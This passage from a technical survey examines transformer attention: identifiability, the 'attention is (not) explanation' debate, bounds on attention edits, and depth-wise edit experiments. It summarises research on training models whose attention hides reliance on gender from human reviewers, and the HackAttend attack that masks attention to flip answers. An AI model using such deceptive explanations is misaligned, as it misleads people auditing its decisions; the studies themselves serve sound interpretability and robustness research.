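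Alternatives drawn at random would easily miss the few that a head can produce, and counting free numbers suggests that there are some. The queries and keys of n tokens contain 128n numbers. Some of this freedom has no effect on the weights. One can transform all queries by an invertible 64 by 64 matrix and undo this in the keys, or add the same vector to every key. This removes 64² + 64 = 4,160 numbers. Reproducing the head's output imposes 64n conditions, which leaves:

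128n − 4,160 − 64n = 64(n − 65)

This is positive for sequences of 66 tokens or more, the same threshold as in the proof. If queries and keys had only 32 numbers each, the result would be negative at every length, and exact alternatives would exist only in exceptional cases.

For attention edits, the objection makes no difference, because an edit can impose weights that the head could never have computed itself.

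Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest two ways to make attention more identifiable. One is to shorten the queries and keys. The other is to give each head value vectors as long as the embeddings (512 numbers in their model) and add the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them. With the longer value vectors, the null space stayed empty up to about 380 tokens. The table shows the percentage accuracy of one-layer encoders on five of the paper's ten tasks.

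| Task | Standard, keys of 64 | Standard, keys of 1 | Long values, keys of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 80.3 | 88.4 | 87.7 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 85.7 | 91.3 | 91.0 |
| News topics (AG News) | 87.0 | 90.6 | 90.1 |
| Question types (TREC) | 78.6 | 83.6 | 80.9 |
| Sentence inference (SNLI) | 65.9 | 67.5 | 66.3 |

Neither change reduced accuracy here. The best results in the table came from a key with a single number, which can only place tokens along one scale. These tasks evidently require very little from attention, so we can't tell from them how the changes would affect accuracy on a task that requires more.

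### Attention as explanation

Researchers often highlight the words with the highest attention weights to explain a prediction. This may mislead if very different weights lead to the same prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether this happens, mainly in recurrent networks rather than transformers. The recurrent networks read a text word by word and then apply a single attention layer.

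They first shuffled the attention weights of trained models. For one negative film review, this typically changed the predicted score by only 0.006. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In the same review, the model had attended mostly to "waste", but attending to "was" gave the same prediction. They found such alternatives for many texts in all their datasets. Patients whom the model correctly identified as diabetic were an exception, probably because a few words in their records were decisive.

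The three-token example applies almost exactly to these classifiers. A yes-or-no prediction depends on a single number computed from the weighted average, so each token's value is effectively one number, and any text of three or more tokens allows other weights that give the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) make a similar point in *Attention is not not Explanation*, noting that an average IMDb review provides 179 weights to produce a single number. Shuffling the weights had more effect when the model had to pick out an answer from a news article.

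Jain and Wallace also compared attention with gradients, which measure how strongly each input word affects the prediction. In the binary classification tasks, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.08 to 0.47 for recurrent networks, but at least 0.65 for simpler models that process each word separately before attention. The correlation is likely lower in recurrent networks because they mix context between words before the attention layer.

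Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that these alternative weights belong to no actual model, because Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text, without using the parameters that normally compute them. They instead trained whole models to make the same predictions as the originals with attention as different as possible. This worked on all four of their datasets, though the weights differed less from the originals than those found text by text.

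They then tested whether the weights carried useful information. They fixed the weights in a simpler model that sees each word without its context, and trained the rest of that model. The table gives F1 scores (1 is perfect) for the recurrent network in the first two columns and the simpler model in the last three.

| Dataset | Learned attention | Equal weights | Simple model, learned weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, adversarial weights |
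|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.404 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.932 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.700 |
| SST reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.812 | 0.592 |

Except on anaemia, the learned weights were far more useful than the adversarial ones, so they were not arbitrary. But on the two sets of film reviews, the recurrent network did nearly as well with equal weights. On two news datasets, the difference between learned and equal weights was under 0.01, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped them. When a task barely needs attention, the small effect of changing the weights is not evidence about attention in general.

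Part of the disagreement was about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its prediction. Several explanations can be plausible at once, so finding an alternative does not refute the first. They accept that alternative weights are a problem for faithfulness.

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019; final version 2020) showed that models can be trained to make predictions using misleading attention weights. Training penalized any attention to chosen words. One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data selected so that gender was a strong clue. BERT's average attention from [CLS] to gendered words fell from 13.9 percent to under 0.001 percent, while accuracy stayed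 at 97.2 percent. With those words removed from the text, accuracy was 95.0 percent.

Pruthi and colleagues found clearer evidence in a second task, where they attached an unrelated sentence to each film review and penalised attention to the review. BERT still judged 90.6 percent of the reviews correctly, compared with 90.8 percent without the penalty and 50.4 percent when they removed the review. In simpler models, they traced how this was possible. Recurrent networks passed information from the penalised words to neighbouring words before attention, and models without such connections made the vectors of the penalised words longer, so that a small weight was enough.

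They also showed three graduate students predictions from recurrent networks that relied on gender, along with the highlighted words for each prediction. The students judged that gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions when the highlights came from ordinary attention, and none when they came from the manipulated attention.

These results concern retraining, which lets the rest of the model adjust to new attention weights. Editing attention in a finished model leaves its parameters unchanged, so the model cannot learn to compensate. The warning applies more to methods like that of Gaci and colleagues, because an encoder retrained to attend equally to different social groups may still let them influence its output unequally.

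Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) found in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* that as attention became sparser, with fewer tokens receiving any weight, it agreed less with other measures of which input words mattered.

The dispute is still open, but researchers now rely less on attention weights alone. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) builds these weights into established explanation methods. A review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), concludes that only interventions can establish which components drive a model's computation. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) edits attention and applies the same standard, comparing the model's outputs with and without the edit instead of taking the new weights as proof of an effect.

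*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the explanatory role of attention contested, and notes that most of the early evidence came from encoders used for classification. Its own experiments, which use decoders, first confirm that an intervention has shifted 16 to 24 percent of the attention, then test whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

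## The argument that late attention edits do little

Edits that fall in the null space leave a head's output exactly as it was, but few edits do. There is another reason to expect late edits to be weak: if the embeddings of a text have become alike, the proportions in which a head mixes them should hardly matter. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. The late embeddings of one text are alike.
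2. Their value vectors are therefore alike too.
3. A head outputs a weighted average of these value vectors.
4. New weights therefore barely move the head's output.
5. Nothing after the head amplifies the change.

### How far new weights can move the output

Take one head and one token, with old attention weights a and new weights b. The head's output changes by:

Δ = Σⱼ (bⱼ − aⱼ) vⱼ

Both sets of weights sum to one, so some tokens gain exactly as much as the others lose. The amount that moves is the total variation between the two sets:

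t = ½ Σⱼ |bⱼ − aⱼ|

Let v⁺ be the average value vector of the tokens that gain weight, with each token counted in proportion to its gain. Let v⁻ be the corresponding average for the tokens that lose weight. Then:

Δ = t (v⁺ − v⁻)

These two averages cannot be further apart than the two most distant value vectors. With diam for that largest distance, this gives the bound:

‖Δ‖ ≤ t · diam

Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*, prove this for edits that keep the k tokens with the highest scores and mask the rest, where t is the weight that the masked tokens had before the edit. The general version follows from a theorem in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002). They prove it by drawing one token according to the old weights and one according to the new. The draws can be paired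 so that they differ only with probability t, and when they do, their value vectors are at most diam apart.

If every value vector contains the same part c, then c appears in both v⁺ and v⁻ and cancels. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, show this for a learned constant that many transformers add to every value vector. The constant passes through the head unchanged, whatever the attention weights, but the model can still depend on it heavily. When they replaced these constants with random numbers between −5 and 5 in a RoBERTa-large model trained to classify film reviews, accuracy fell from 96 to 49 percent, which is about chance.

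Suppose, for example, that an edit changes the weights on four tokens from (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) to (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). One token gains 0.6 and the other three lose 0.6 in total, so t is 0.6. The table shows the effect of this edit on four widely spread value vectors, and then on the same vectors shrunk tenfold and moved to surround the point (4, 0).

| | Spread out | Shrunk around (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
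| Value vectors | (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) | (4.1, 0), (4, 0.1), (3.9, 0), (4, −0.1) |
| Old output | (−0.2, −0.2) | (3.98, −0.02) |
| New output | (0.6, 0) | (4.06, 0) |
| Length of the change | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Change relative to the old output | 292% | 2% |
| Bound: t · diam | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Bound: 2t · longest value vector | 1.2 | 4.92 |

The bound in the last row is cruder, but *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) and Ruiz Williams (2026), in *Attention-Mass Condensation for Sparse Decoding*, both use it. It works equally well for the spread-out vectors but is about 40 times too high for the shrunk ones, because it doesn't account for the shared part cancelling.

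So it follows that an edit barely changes the output if the value vectors are alike. The bound is also small whenever t is small, so an edit that moves very little weight cannot test the argument.

### Hard to identify does not mean alike

The argument starts from token identifiability, but it works only if the embeddings are similar. Brunner and colleagues define identifiability without any condition on how far apart the embeddings are.

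If a late layer kept only each word's part of speech and gave each of four classes one of the spread-out vectors in the table, a 58-token text would have only four different embeddings. A lookup could then find at most 4 of the 58 tokens, so token identifiability would be at most 7 percent. But if the value matrix left these vectors unchanged, moving attention weight from one class to another would shift the output as much as it does in the table.

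We can just as easily construct the opposite case. Suppose the spread-out vectors are the input embeddings of four words, and the shrunk ones are their embeddings at a late layer. Subtracting (4, 0) and multiplying by ten recovers every word exactly, so token identifiability is 100 percent, yet the edit moves the output by only 2 percent.

The recovery rate is therefore not evidence for or against the argument, whether it is 93 percent, as in BERT at layer 12, or only 10 percent. Testing the premise that late embeddings are alike requires measuring their similarity directly, and the results differ widely between models.

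### From embeddings to value vectors

Similar embeddings may still have different value vectors, because a head's value matrix can discard the part that all tokens share and magnify the rest.

The shrunk vectors can also serve as embeddings. The cosine between any two of them is above 0.998. If the value matrix sets the first number to zero and multiplies the second by ten, the value vectors are (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1). The edit then moves the output from (0, −0.2) to (0, 0), removing everything the head contributed.

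Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found something similar in the largest version of DINOv2, an image encoder. This version has registers, which are blank tokens where the model can store information about the whole picture. In the second-to-last layer, the longest register vector had an average cosine of 0.9989 between different pictures because of a few huge dimensions. Layer normalisation scales these dimensions down before the next attention step, and the key and value matrices can filter out what remains of them, so the high cosine doesn't show that the register lacks information specific to each picture. Lappe and Giese compared one token across many pictures, but the same mechanism could apply to different tokens within a single picture.

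A value matrix can also shrink differences, and Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's value and output matrices tend to shrink their inputs. The cosine between embeddings therefore doesn't show whether late attention edits do little. Applying the bound requires measuring the distances between the value vectors, preferably after multiplying them by the output matrix, and comparing those distances with the length of the output.

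### Edits that change the total weight

The shared part cancels only if the new weights still sum to one. Some edits break this condition, such as deleting a token's weight without giving it to the others, or switching a head off entirely.

With the shrunk value vectors, deleting the weight of 0.4 on the last token moves the output from (3.98, −0.02) to (2.38, 0.02), a change of 40 percent. Dividing the deleted weight among the other three tokens brings the output back to (3.97, 0.03), 1.4 percent from the original. Switching the head off changes the output by 100 percent.

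The argument therefore does not apply to deletions without renormalisation, even when all value vectors are nearly identical. A strong effect from switching off late heads would not refute it, because those heads may have been supplying the part that the value vectors share.

### What can happen to a small change

The last premise concerns the part of the network between the edited head and the model's answer. Ruiz Williams accounts for this part in a bound by multiplying the change at each layer by a "downstream gain", the largest factor by which the rest of the network can amplify that change. He notes that these gains are hard to bound tightly in a real transformer.

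Some of the gain may come from the read-out. Suppose a classifier takes the first number of the output vector, subtracts 4, multiplies the result by 100 and returns "yes" if the score is positive. With the shrunk value vectors, the edit raises the score from −2 to 6 and changes the answer to "yes", although the output vector moves by only 2 percent.

Training could well produce such a classifier. If the embeddings of every text contain (4, 0), that part cannot distinguish one text from another, so the classifier has to rely on the small differences around it. But the part that a text's tokens share might also vary from text to text. In a favourable review, for instance, every token's late embedding might contain the same signal for "favourable". A classifier can then use this signal directly, and reweighting the tokens will not remove it.

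The effect of a small change also depends on how close the decision was. Ruiz Williams shows that if an edit moves each answer's score by at most δ, the winning answer stays the same as long as it led by more than 2δ. He tested how often this stability fails in Qwen2-0.5B, a small decoder, by letting each head attend to only 97 to 769 positions in texts of roughly 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. In all 60 runs, the edited model's output differed from the unedited model's within 43 word choices. Yet in seven of the nine conditions with at least 193 positions, the median perplexity, a measure of prediction error, changed by no more than 5 percent. Most predictions hardly changed, but a close one eventually flipped. A classifier makes only one decision per text, so it has fewer chances to flip. The test also restricted attention outside the late layers.

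Later attention layers can also add to the gain, because the altered embeddings they receive can change their attention weights as well as their value vectors. In *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) studied a single attention layer with random weights and changed one token's embedding by a vector no longer than the embedding itself. They proved that if the embeddings have enough dimensions relative to the number of tokens, some such change alters the layer's output by a substantial fraction, however long the text. A sizeable share of the other tokens then put almost all their attention weight on the altered one. In an ordinary fully connected layer, the largest possible effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for a text of n tokens.

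This shows what attention can do in the worst case, when the alteration is chosen for maximum effect and may be as large as the token itself. A late edit that moves an embedding by 2 percent may have no such effect. After an edit in the last layer, no attention layers remain, so only the feed-forward block, the normalisations and the read-out can enlarge the change.

### A classifier that uses only [CLS]

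If a 12-layer encoder classifies texts from the top-layer [CLS] embedding alone, changing how "flooded" attends to "river" in layer 12 has no effect on the answer. The likeness of the tokens has nothing to do with this. With F for the residual connections, normalisations, feed-forward block and output matrix, and with a single head for simplicity, the [CLS] embedding is:

e_CLS¹² = F(e_CLS¹¹, Σⱼ a_CLS,ⱼ vⱼ)

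The only attention weights in this formula are those in the [CLS] row of layer 12. In a 58-token text, replacing the other 57 rows with any values would not change the classification, however much the value vectors differ. Masking "river" for every token in layer 12 therefore has the same effect on the classification as masking it for [CLS] alone.

This argument holds only in the last layer. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024) points out that considering only the first output position is valid for a single attention layer but not for a stack of them.

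The same reasoning can be used to check methods that estimate which embeddings a prediction depends on. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) used a classifier that read only the last-layer [CLS] embedding, so any importance a method assigned to other last-layer embeddings was an error. The DiffMask method gave the [CLS] embedding the highest importance in that layer in 99 percent of validation examples, compared with 71 percent for an earlier method.

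Editing whole attention matrices in the last layer of such a classifier therefore mostly changes weights that cannot affect its prediction. Editing randomly chosen rows may have no effect, but that result would not be evidence about the value vectors.

### Other reasons for a weak late edit

Late attention edits are not always weak. In *Attention Speaks Volumes*, Adiga (2025) found that bias in four language models was concentrated in roughly the last third of the layers, and reduced it by scaling attention there. When a late edit is weak even though the edited attention rows feed the read-out, similar value vectors are only one of several possible causes.

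By layer 12, [CLS] may already contain all the information needed from "flooded". Masking that word then removes only a second copy of the information, however distinct the word's value vector is. Lappe and Giese compared the [CLS] embedding at each layer with the final one in four sizes of DINOv2 without registers. In the three smaller models, the embedding changed sharply at the last layer. In the largest, with 1.1 billion parameters, it was already close to its final state one layer earlier, which leaves a last-layer edit much less to influence.

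**The residual connection dominates.** In the example with spread-out value vectors, the edit moves the attention output by 0.82. If the old embedding is (10, 0), adding it to the attention output gives (9.8, −0.2) before the edit and (10.6, 0) after, a change of only 8 percent. The tokens are as distinct as before, but attention contributes too little for the edit to matter much. Lappe and Giese found that in the largest DINOv2 model, the vector carried forward by the residual connection was also much longer than the contribution from the image patches. The two causes can therefore occur together, but they are different, because the length of the attention output does not determine whether it repeats what [CLS] already contains or adds something new.

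**Few layers remain to spread the change.** Suppose an edit changes the embedding of "flooded" in a 50-token text, and the classifier uses only [CLS]. If the edit comes after layer 11, the change can reach the final [CLS] embedding only through the attention of [CLS] to "flooded" in layer 12. A change made after layer 10 has 50 possible routes, one through each position, and a change made after layer 9 has 2,500. More routes don't guarantee a larger effect, because each carries only a fraction of the change and the fractions may cancel out. Still, in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, the effect of replacing one input word with a close substitute tended to increase from layer to layer, except at the last. The experiment used the substitutes with the least impact on each of 500 texts. It changed words, not attention weights, so it shows only that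 differences can grow with depth.

### Telling the explanations apart

The change in the final answer looks the same under all these explanations. To tell them apart, an experiment also has to measure the head's output, the embedding that leaves the layer and the read-out.

| Explanation | Results that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The value vectors are alike | Distances between them are small compared with the head's output. Edits that keep the total weight at one barely change that output, while switching the head off changes it a lot. |
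| The information has already moved | The edit clearly changes the [CLS] embedding but not the answer. Masking the same word in every layer does change the answer. |
| The residual connection dominates | The edit clearly changes the head's output but not the embedding. Switching off all attention in the layer also changes the embedding very little. |
| Few layers remain | The edited token's own embedding changes clearly, but the read-out does not. A change of the same size in an earlier layer has more effect. |

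One could also keep the attention weights and replace a late layer's value vectors with those from another text. If late attention edits have little effect only because the value vectors within each text are similar, this swap can still have a strong effect, since vectors from different texts need not be similar. If the residual connection dominates, the swap should also have little effect.

Comparing encoders of different depth would help isolate the effect of the remaining layers. Layer 10 is near the top of a 12-layer encoder but not of a 24-layer one. If an edit's effect depends mainly on how many layers follow it, the same edit at layer 10 should have a larger effect in the deeper model, provided the value vectors are about equally spread out in both.

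If late attention edits do little because the token embeddings are alike, then for edits that move the same amount of attention weight, the change in a head's output should depend on how far apart the value vectors are, not on the layer itself. An edit in a late layer with widely spread value vectors should then change the head's output as much as an edit in an early layer. If the head's output changes but the model's answer doesn't, the cause must lie after the head.

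## Experiments that change attention at different depths

A direct test of the argument would measure, at each layer of one encoder, how similar a text's token embeddings are and how much an attention edit changes the output. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that does this. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* comes closest, but it edits words rather than attention. Studies that edit attention at different depths mostly measure only task performance, so we have to infer from each study's design whether similar embeddings could explain the result.

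The effect of changing attention also depends heavily on whether the model is retrained afterwards. Only an edit without retraining shows how much a finished model relies on its attention. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) compared edits with and without retraining in recurrent networks with a single attention layer. On film reviews, equal weights lowered accuracy by 0.8 points if the network had trained with them, and by 6.3 points if it had trained with ordinary attention. On one translation dataset, the score of 31.3 fell by 10.4 points with retraining and 29.4 points without it.

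### Masking most of BERT's attention

Brahma, Zablotskaia and Mimno (2022), in *Breaking BERT*, used a mask to limit which tokens could attend to each other in BERT-base, then fine-tuned the masked model for ten epochs. Each token kept about two connections. In the nine-token sentences of CoLA, a test of grammaticality, the mask removed 78 percent of token pairs. In MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the inputs average 34 tokens and the mask removed 94 percent. The remaining connections linked neighbouring words, words related in a syntax tree, words with similar meanings or random words.

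The experiments masked attention in a growing number of layers, either from the top down or from the bottom up. Performance fell faster when masking started from the bottom. On CoLA, with up to four top layers masked, only one comparison showed a statistically detectable difference from full attention. MNLI was more sensitive to masking. Once the mask covered more than a few layers, training became unstable and accuracy fell to that of always choosing the most common answer.

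The evidence for a contrast between early and late layers is weaker than it looks. Brahma and colleagues repeated their runs only on CoLA, where masking the bottom layers made no significant difference either, except with the neighbour pattern. They ran each setting once on the two larger tasks. The paper is also inconsistent about the last layer, which was left unmasked according to the text but masked according to a figure caption. If it was unmasked, [CLS] could still gather information from every token in that layer, which would make the masks below it much less harmful.

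The result can be explained without assuming that the tokens are similar. With the neighbour mask, information moves one position per layer, and two tokens in an MNLI input are on average seven positions apart. If the mask covers only the top layers, the lower layers have already connected every pair of tokens directly. When it covers the bottom layers instead, the upper layers receive embeddings with little context, and less depth remains for using context. This fits the explanation that information has already moved between tokens before the late layers.

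BERT does not inherently need dense attention either. Brahma and colleagues also pretrained a model from scratch in which each head learned how many neighbours to attend to. At 76 percent sparsity, it reached 81.4 percent accuracy on MNLI, compared with 82.9 percent for full attention. That sparsity would leave about eight connections per token in a typical input, rather than two, so this result is only roughly comparable with those of the fine-tuned models.

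### Equal weights in a single layer

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base for seven tasks and then edited its attention. They describe no further training after the edit. They gave every token the same attention weight, either in one head or in all 12 heads of a layer. Each edited head then adds the same vector at every position.

On every task, at least one such edit to a single head improved performance, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The largest gain from editing a whole layer was 3.2 points, on RTE, a small inference dataset. On two larger tasks, MNLI and QNLI, editing a layer lowered performance by up to 0.2 points.

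That gain of 3.2 points came from layer 1. If late edits were harmless because late tokens are alike, edits to layer 1 should be among the most harmful, because its tokens are still distinct. The gain may be noise, since it amounts to only nine of RTE's 277 validation examples and was the best result among 84 combinations of layer and task. Still, these results give no reason to single out the late layers. A fine-tuned BERT apparently still works with equal attention weights in one layer, perhaps because the other 11 layers still pass on the information.

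Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, found that making attention weights equal did more harm in deep layers than in shallow ones. They edited one layer of the released BERT-base model at a time, without retraining. They then used a linear model to predict, from the edited layer's embeddings, the brain activity of eight people who had read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel in a scanner. Equal weights improved predictions from layers 1 to 6 for contexts of up to 25 words, but worsened predictions from all deeper layers except the last. Because the linear model used the edited layer's embeddings directly, processing in later layers could not mask or correct the effect of the edit.

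They then tested whether the edited models could choose the right verb form, for example "is" or "are" in "the game that the guard hates [MASK] bad". The table averages their results over 13 sentence types, weighting each type equally.

| Layer with equal weights | Average accuracy (percent) | Largest gain on one type (points) | Largest loss on one type (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | | |
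| 1 | 88.3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 88.2 | 8 | 7 |
| 6 | 88.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 11 | 86.2 | 1 | 7 |

The early edits helped on some types of sentence and hurt on others, while the edit to layer 11 almost always hurt or made no difference. The average loss of 2.3 points is modest, but the claim about late edits predicts the opposite. Toneva and Wehbe had picked layer 11 because the edit worsened its predictions of brain activity most, so other late layers may be less sensitive.

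A more serious problem is that, besides changing the attention weights, they replaced the layer's value matrix with the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's value and output matrices tend to shrink their inputs, so the edited layer may have added a much longer vector than usual to every token. The harm in deep layers could come from that longer vector or from losing the learned values, rather than from the equal weights.

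### The same weights for every text

Hassid and colleagues tested their constant attention weights, averaged over many texts, in the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They kept the encoder frozen and trained only a small classifier on top. Performance on six tasks fell by 8 percent on average when they replaced the weights in every head, but barely fell when they replaced them in half the heads. The table shows how several constant patterns affected RoBERTa-base when they replaced the weights in every head.

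| Attention weights | Grammaticality (CoLA) | Inference (MNLI) | Finding names | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Average over texts | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| More weight on nearby tokens | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Each token attends only to itself | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| All heads switched off | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

The loss averaged 8 percent and varied widely between tasks. The paper gives 20 percent as the largest loss, but the grammaticality score fell by a third. Models that performed better with their original attention tended to lose more.

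In two of the constant patterns, the average over texts and each token attending only to itself, each token's attention weights sum to one. If the value vectors of a text were alike in every layer, both patterns would give nearly the same head outputs and results. But on finding names, they scored 0.89 and 0.55 respectively, so the value vectors must differ enough, at least in some layers, for the weights to matter a lot. The table doesn't show which layers, because the edit covered all of them.

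The small loss from using average attention weights is weaker evidence than it seems. In about 90 percent of the averaged matrices, tokens attend mostly to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40 percent of the heads put most of their weight on [CLS] or [SEP]. If a head's attention pattern is much the same in every text, replacing its weights with their average barely changes them, so its output can't change much either, however distinct the value vectors are.

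Hassid and colleagues also replaced heads in order of depth on MNLI, once from the first layer up and once from the last layer down. At every fraction of heads replaced, both orders did worse than choosing heads by a learned estimate of how much each one depended on its own weights. Depth alone is therefore not the best guide to which heads need their own weights. The design also favours late edits, because the classifier reads every layer. If an edit damages the top layers, this classifier can still use the intact embeddings from the layers below, but one that reads only the final [CLS] embedding can't.

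### Edits that flip BERT's answers

Vashishth and colleagues found that shuffling the attention weights in recurrent networks typically lowered accuracy on single texts by 1 to 8 points. They then fine-tuned BERT and shuffled its attention weights in more and more layers, without retraining, and found a substantial effect on both single texts and pairs of texts. In an encoder-decoder transformer for translation, shuffling the decoder's attention to the encoder did some of the greatest damage, since this nearly stops the source sentence from influencing the translation.

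These experiments show that BERT depends on its attention weights. But the edits accumulate across layers, so we can't determine from their total effect what late layers contribute.

Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention*, searched for the most harmful attention edits. Their method, HackAttend, ranks the layers and heads of a fine-tuned BERT-base by how much masking each one lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer. Without retraining the model, it then uses gradients to choose 1 percent of the attention weights in a head, masks them, and repeats this in further heads until the answer changes or no heads remain. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

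| Task | Accuracy before (percent) | Flipped by HackAttend (percent) | Flipped by random masks (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about dialogues (DREAM) | 64.7 | 98.9 | 61.7 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 39.6 | 99.9 | 88.4 |
| Logic questions (ReClor) | 51.8 | 100.0 | 77.9 |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 93.9 | 27.4 | 0.6 |

On the first three tasks, the successful masks were most often in layer 12, BERT's last layer. This contradicts any general claim that changing attention there does little.

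However, editing 1 percent of the weights can still be a large change. In a 75-token input, about the average for DREAM, an attention matrix has 5,625 weights, so 1 percent is about 56. If the classifier reads only the [CLS] embedding, only 75 weights in each layer-12 head can affect the answer, and gradients can be used to find them. The mask could then remove three quarters of the weights that matter in that head. In a 25-token film-review sentence, it could remove only a quarter of them, which may be one reason SST-2 was more robust. Liong and colleagues suggest another, that a few keywords are often enough to judge sentiment.

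The masks may also have been larger than stated. Inputs have at most 128 tokens, and 1 percent of a 128 × 128 matrix is about 164 weights. Yet the paper reports an average of 611 masked weights per edited matrix on DREAM, which is more than the 492 for three answer options of maximum length combined.

Random masks flipped most answers on the first three tasks, but there were an average of 40 to 76 attempts per question. The model probably also chose many of its original answers by a narrow margin. On HellaSwag, which has four options, it was right only 39.6 percent of the time. A small change in a head's output can flip an answer chosen by a narrow margin, so we can't tell from these results how distinct the late value vectors were.

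### Decoders: replacing what late layers read

The evidence that late edits do little is stronger for decoders, although many of the experiments change attention's input embeddings rather than its weights. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) tested four decoders with 6 to 7 billion parameters, without training them. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" and, at one layer, replaced the embedding of "Italy" with that of "France" from another prompt. The answer changed to "Paris" when they made the swap in the lower layers, but remained "Rome" when they made it in the top third of the model.

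This experiment is similar to swapping value vectors between texts, but it also changes the keys and therefore the attention weights. The two questions differ in only one word, so the late embeddings of "Italy" and "France" might be alike, and that similarity could explain the result.

In a second experiment, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the embeddings of all earlier tokens with random vectors of the same length in roughly the top 30 percent of layers. The models still named capitals as accurately as before. Apart from their length, the random vectors have nothing in common with the originals, so similarity can't explain why accuracy held. The position that produces the answer had probably already collected the information it needed.

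They also tried skipping attention altogether from a certain layer upwards, and freezing, in which every later layer reads the earlier tokens' embeddings from one fixed layer. The table shows roughly the earliest layer at which each edit leaves performance intact. The models that answered text questions have 32 layers.

| Model and task | Freezing | Random vectors | Skipping attention |
|---|---|---|---|
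| Three models, capitals | 15 | 20 to 25 | 20 to 25 |
| Llama2-7B, questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 18 to 20 | 25 to 27 | 27 |
| Yi-6B, SQuAD | 25 | Never | Never |
| Mistral-7B, SQuAD | 30 | Never | Never |
| Llemma-7B, single-digit arithmetic | 16 | Top 10 percent | Never |

Mistral needed nearly all its layers for SQuAD, although it behaved like the other models on the capitals task. The depth at which information stops moving therefore depends on both the model and the task.

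In arithmetic, freezing the top half of the model did no harm, but skipping attention reduced accuracy to chance, regardless of the layer at which the skipping began. The late layers evidently still had to attend to the earlier tokens, even though those tokens needed no further processing. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest this is because every token in a sum is critical to the answer. Skipping attention also removes any component that the value vectors share, so the result doesn't show that the late value vectors were distinct.

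### Decoders: changing the weights

In *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Large Language Models*, Mu, Wu and colleagues (2024) changed the attention weights in LLaMA3-8B without retraining. For each pair of adjacent layers, they either copied the lower layer's attention weights into the upper one or used equal weights. When copying, they matched heads by position. This is hardly better than matching them at random, because the order of heads within a layer has no meaning.

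In shallow layers, even copied attention weights could make performance collapse. In deep layers, equal weights often had little effect, though this depended on the task. To keep 90 percent of its performance, the model needed accurate weights only in its shallow layers for PIQA (questions about everyday physical situations), in the first half of its layers for MMLU (exam questions), and in most layers for GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

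Mu and colleagues attribute the insensitivity of deep layers to the residual connection. Embeddings tend to grow with depth, so attention in later layers can change them less. This alone does not explain why late attention still matters for mathematics. One possible reason is that mathematical solutions are long, so small errors have more chances to make them wrong.

Early edits may also do extra damage by making tokens more alike. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* reports that in most heads of trained decoders, more even attention increases the similarity between tokens. Equal weights in an early layer would then pass more similar embeddings to every layer above, whereas an edit near the top affects only a few layers. On this account, the early edit causes the similarity, and similarity is not why the late edit is weak.

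Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, argue explicitly from the similarity of tokens. According to their theorem, as tokens become parallel, their queries and keys give almost constant scores, so attention becomes a plain average and the head can no longer distinguish between tokens. But query and key matrices, like value matrices, can magnify the small remaining differences.

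They also cite earlier findings that late layers change embeddings less than early ones do. Those findings are based on the cosine between a token's embedding before and after a layer, which measures how little the layer changes each token, not how similar the tokens of a text are to each other. The findings therefore fit the residual explanation better.

The experiment removes the queries and keys from eight of the 32 layers of LLaMA3.1-8B without retraining the model. In those layers, each token receives only its own value vector. The table gives the model's average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with layers numbered from 0.

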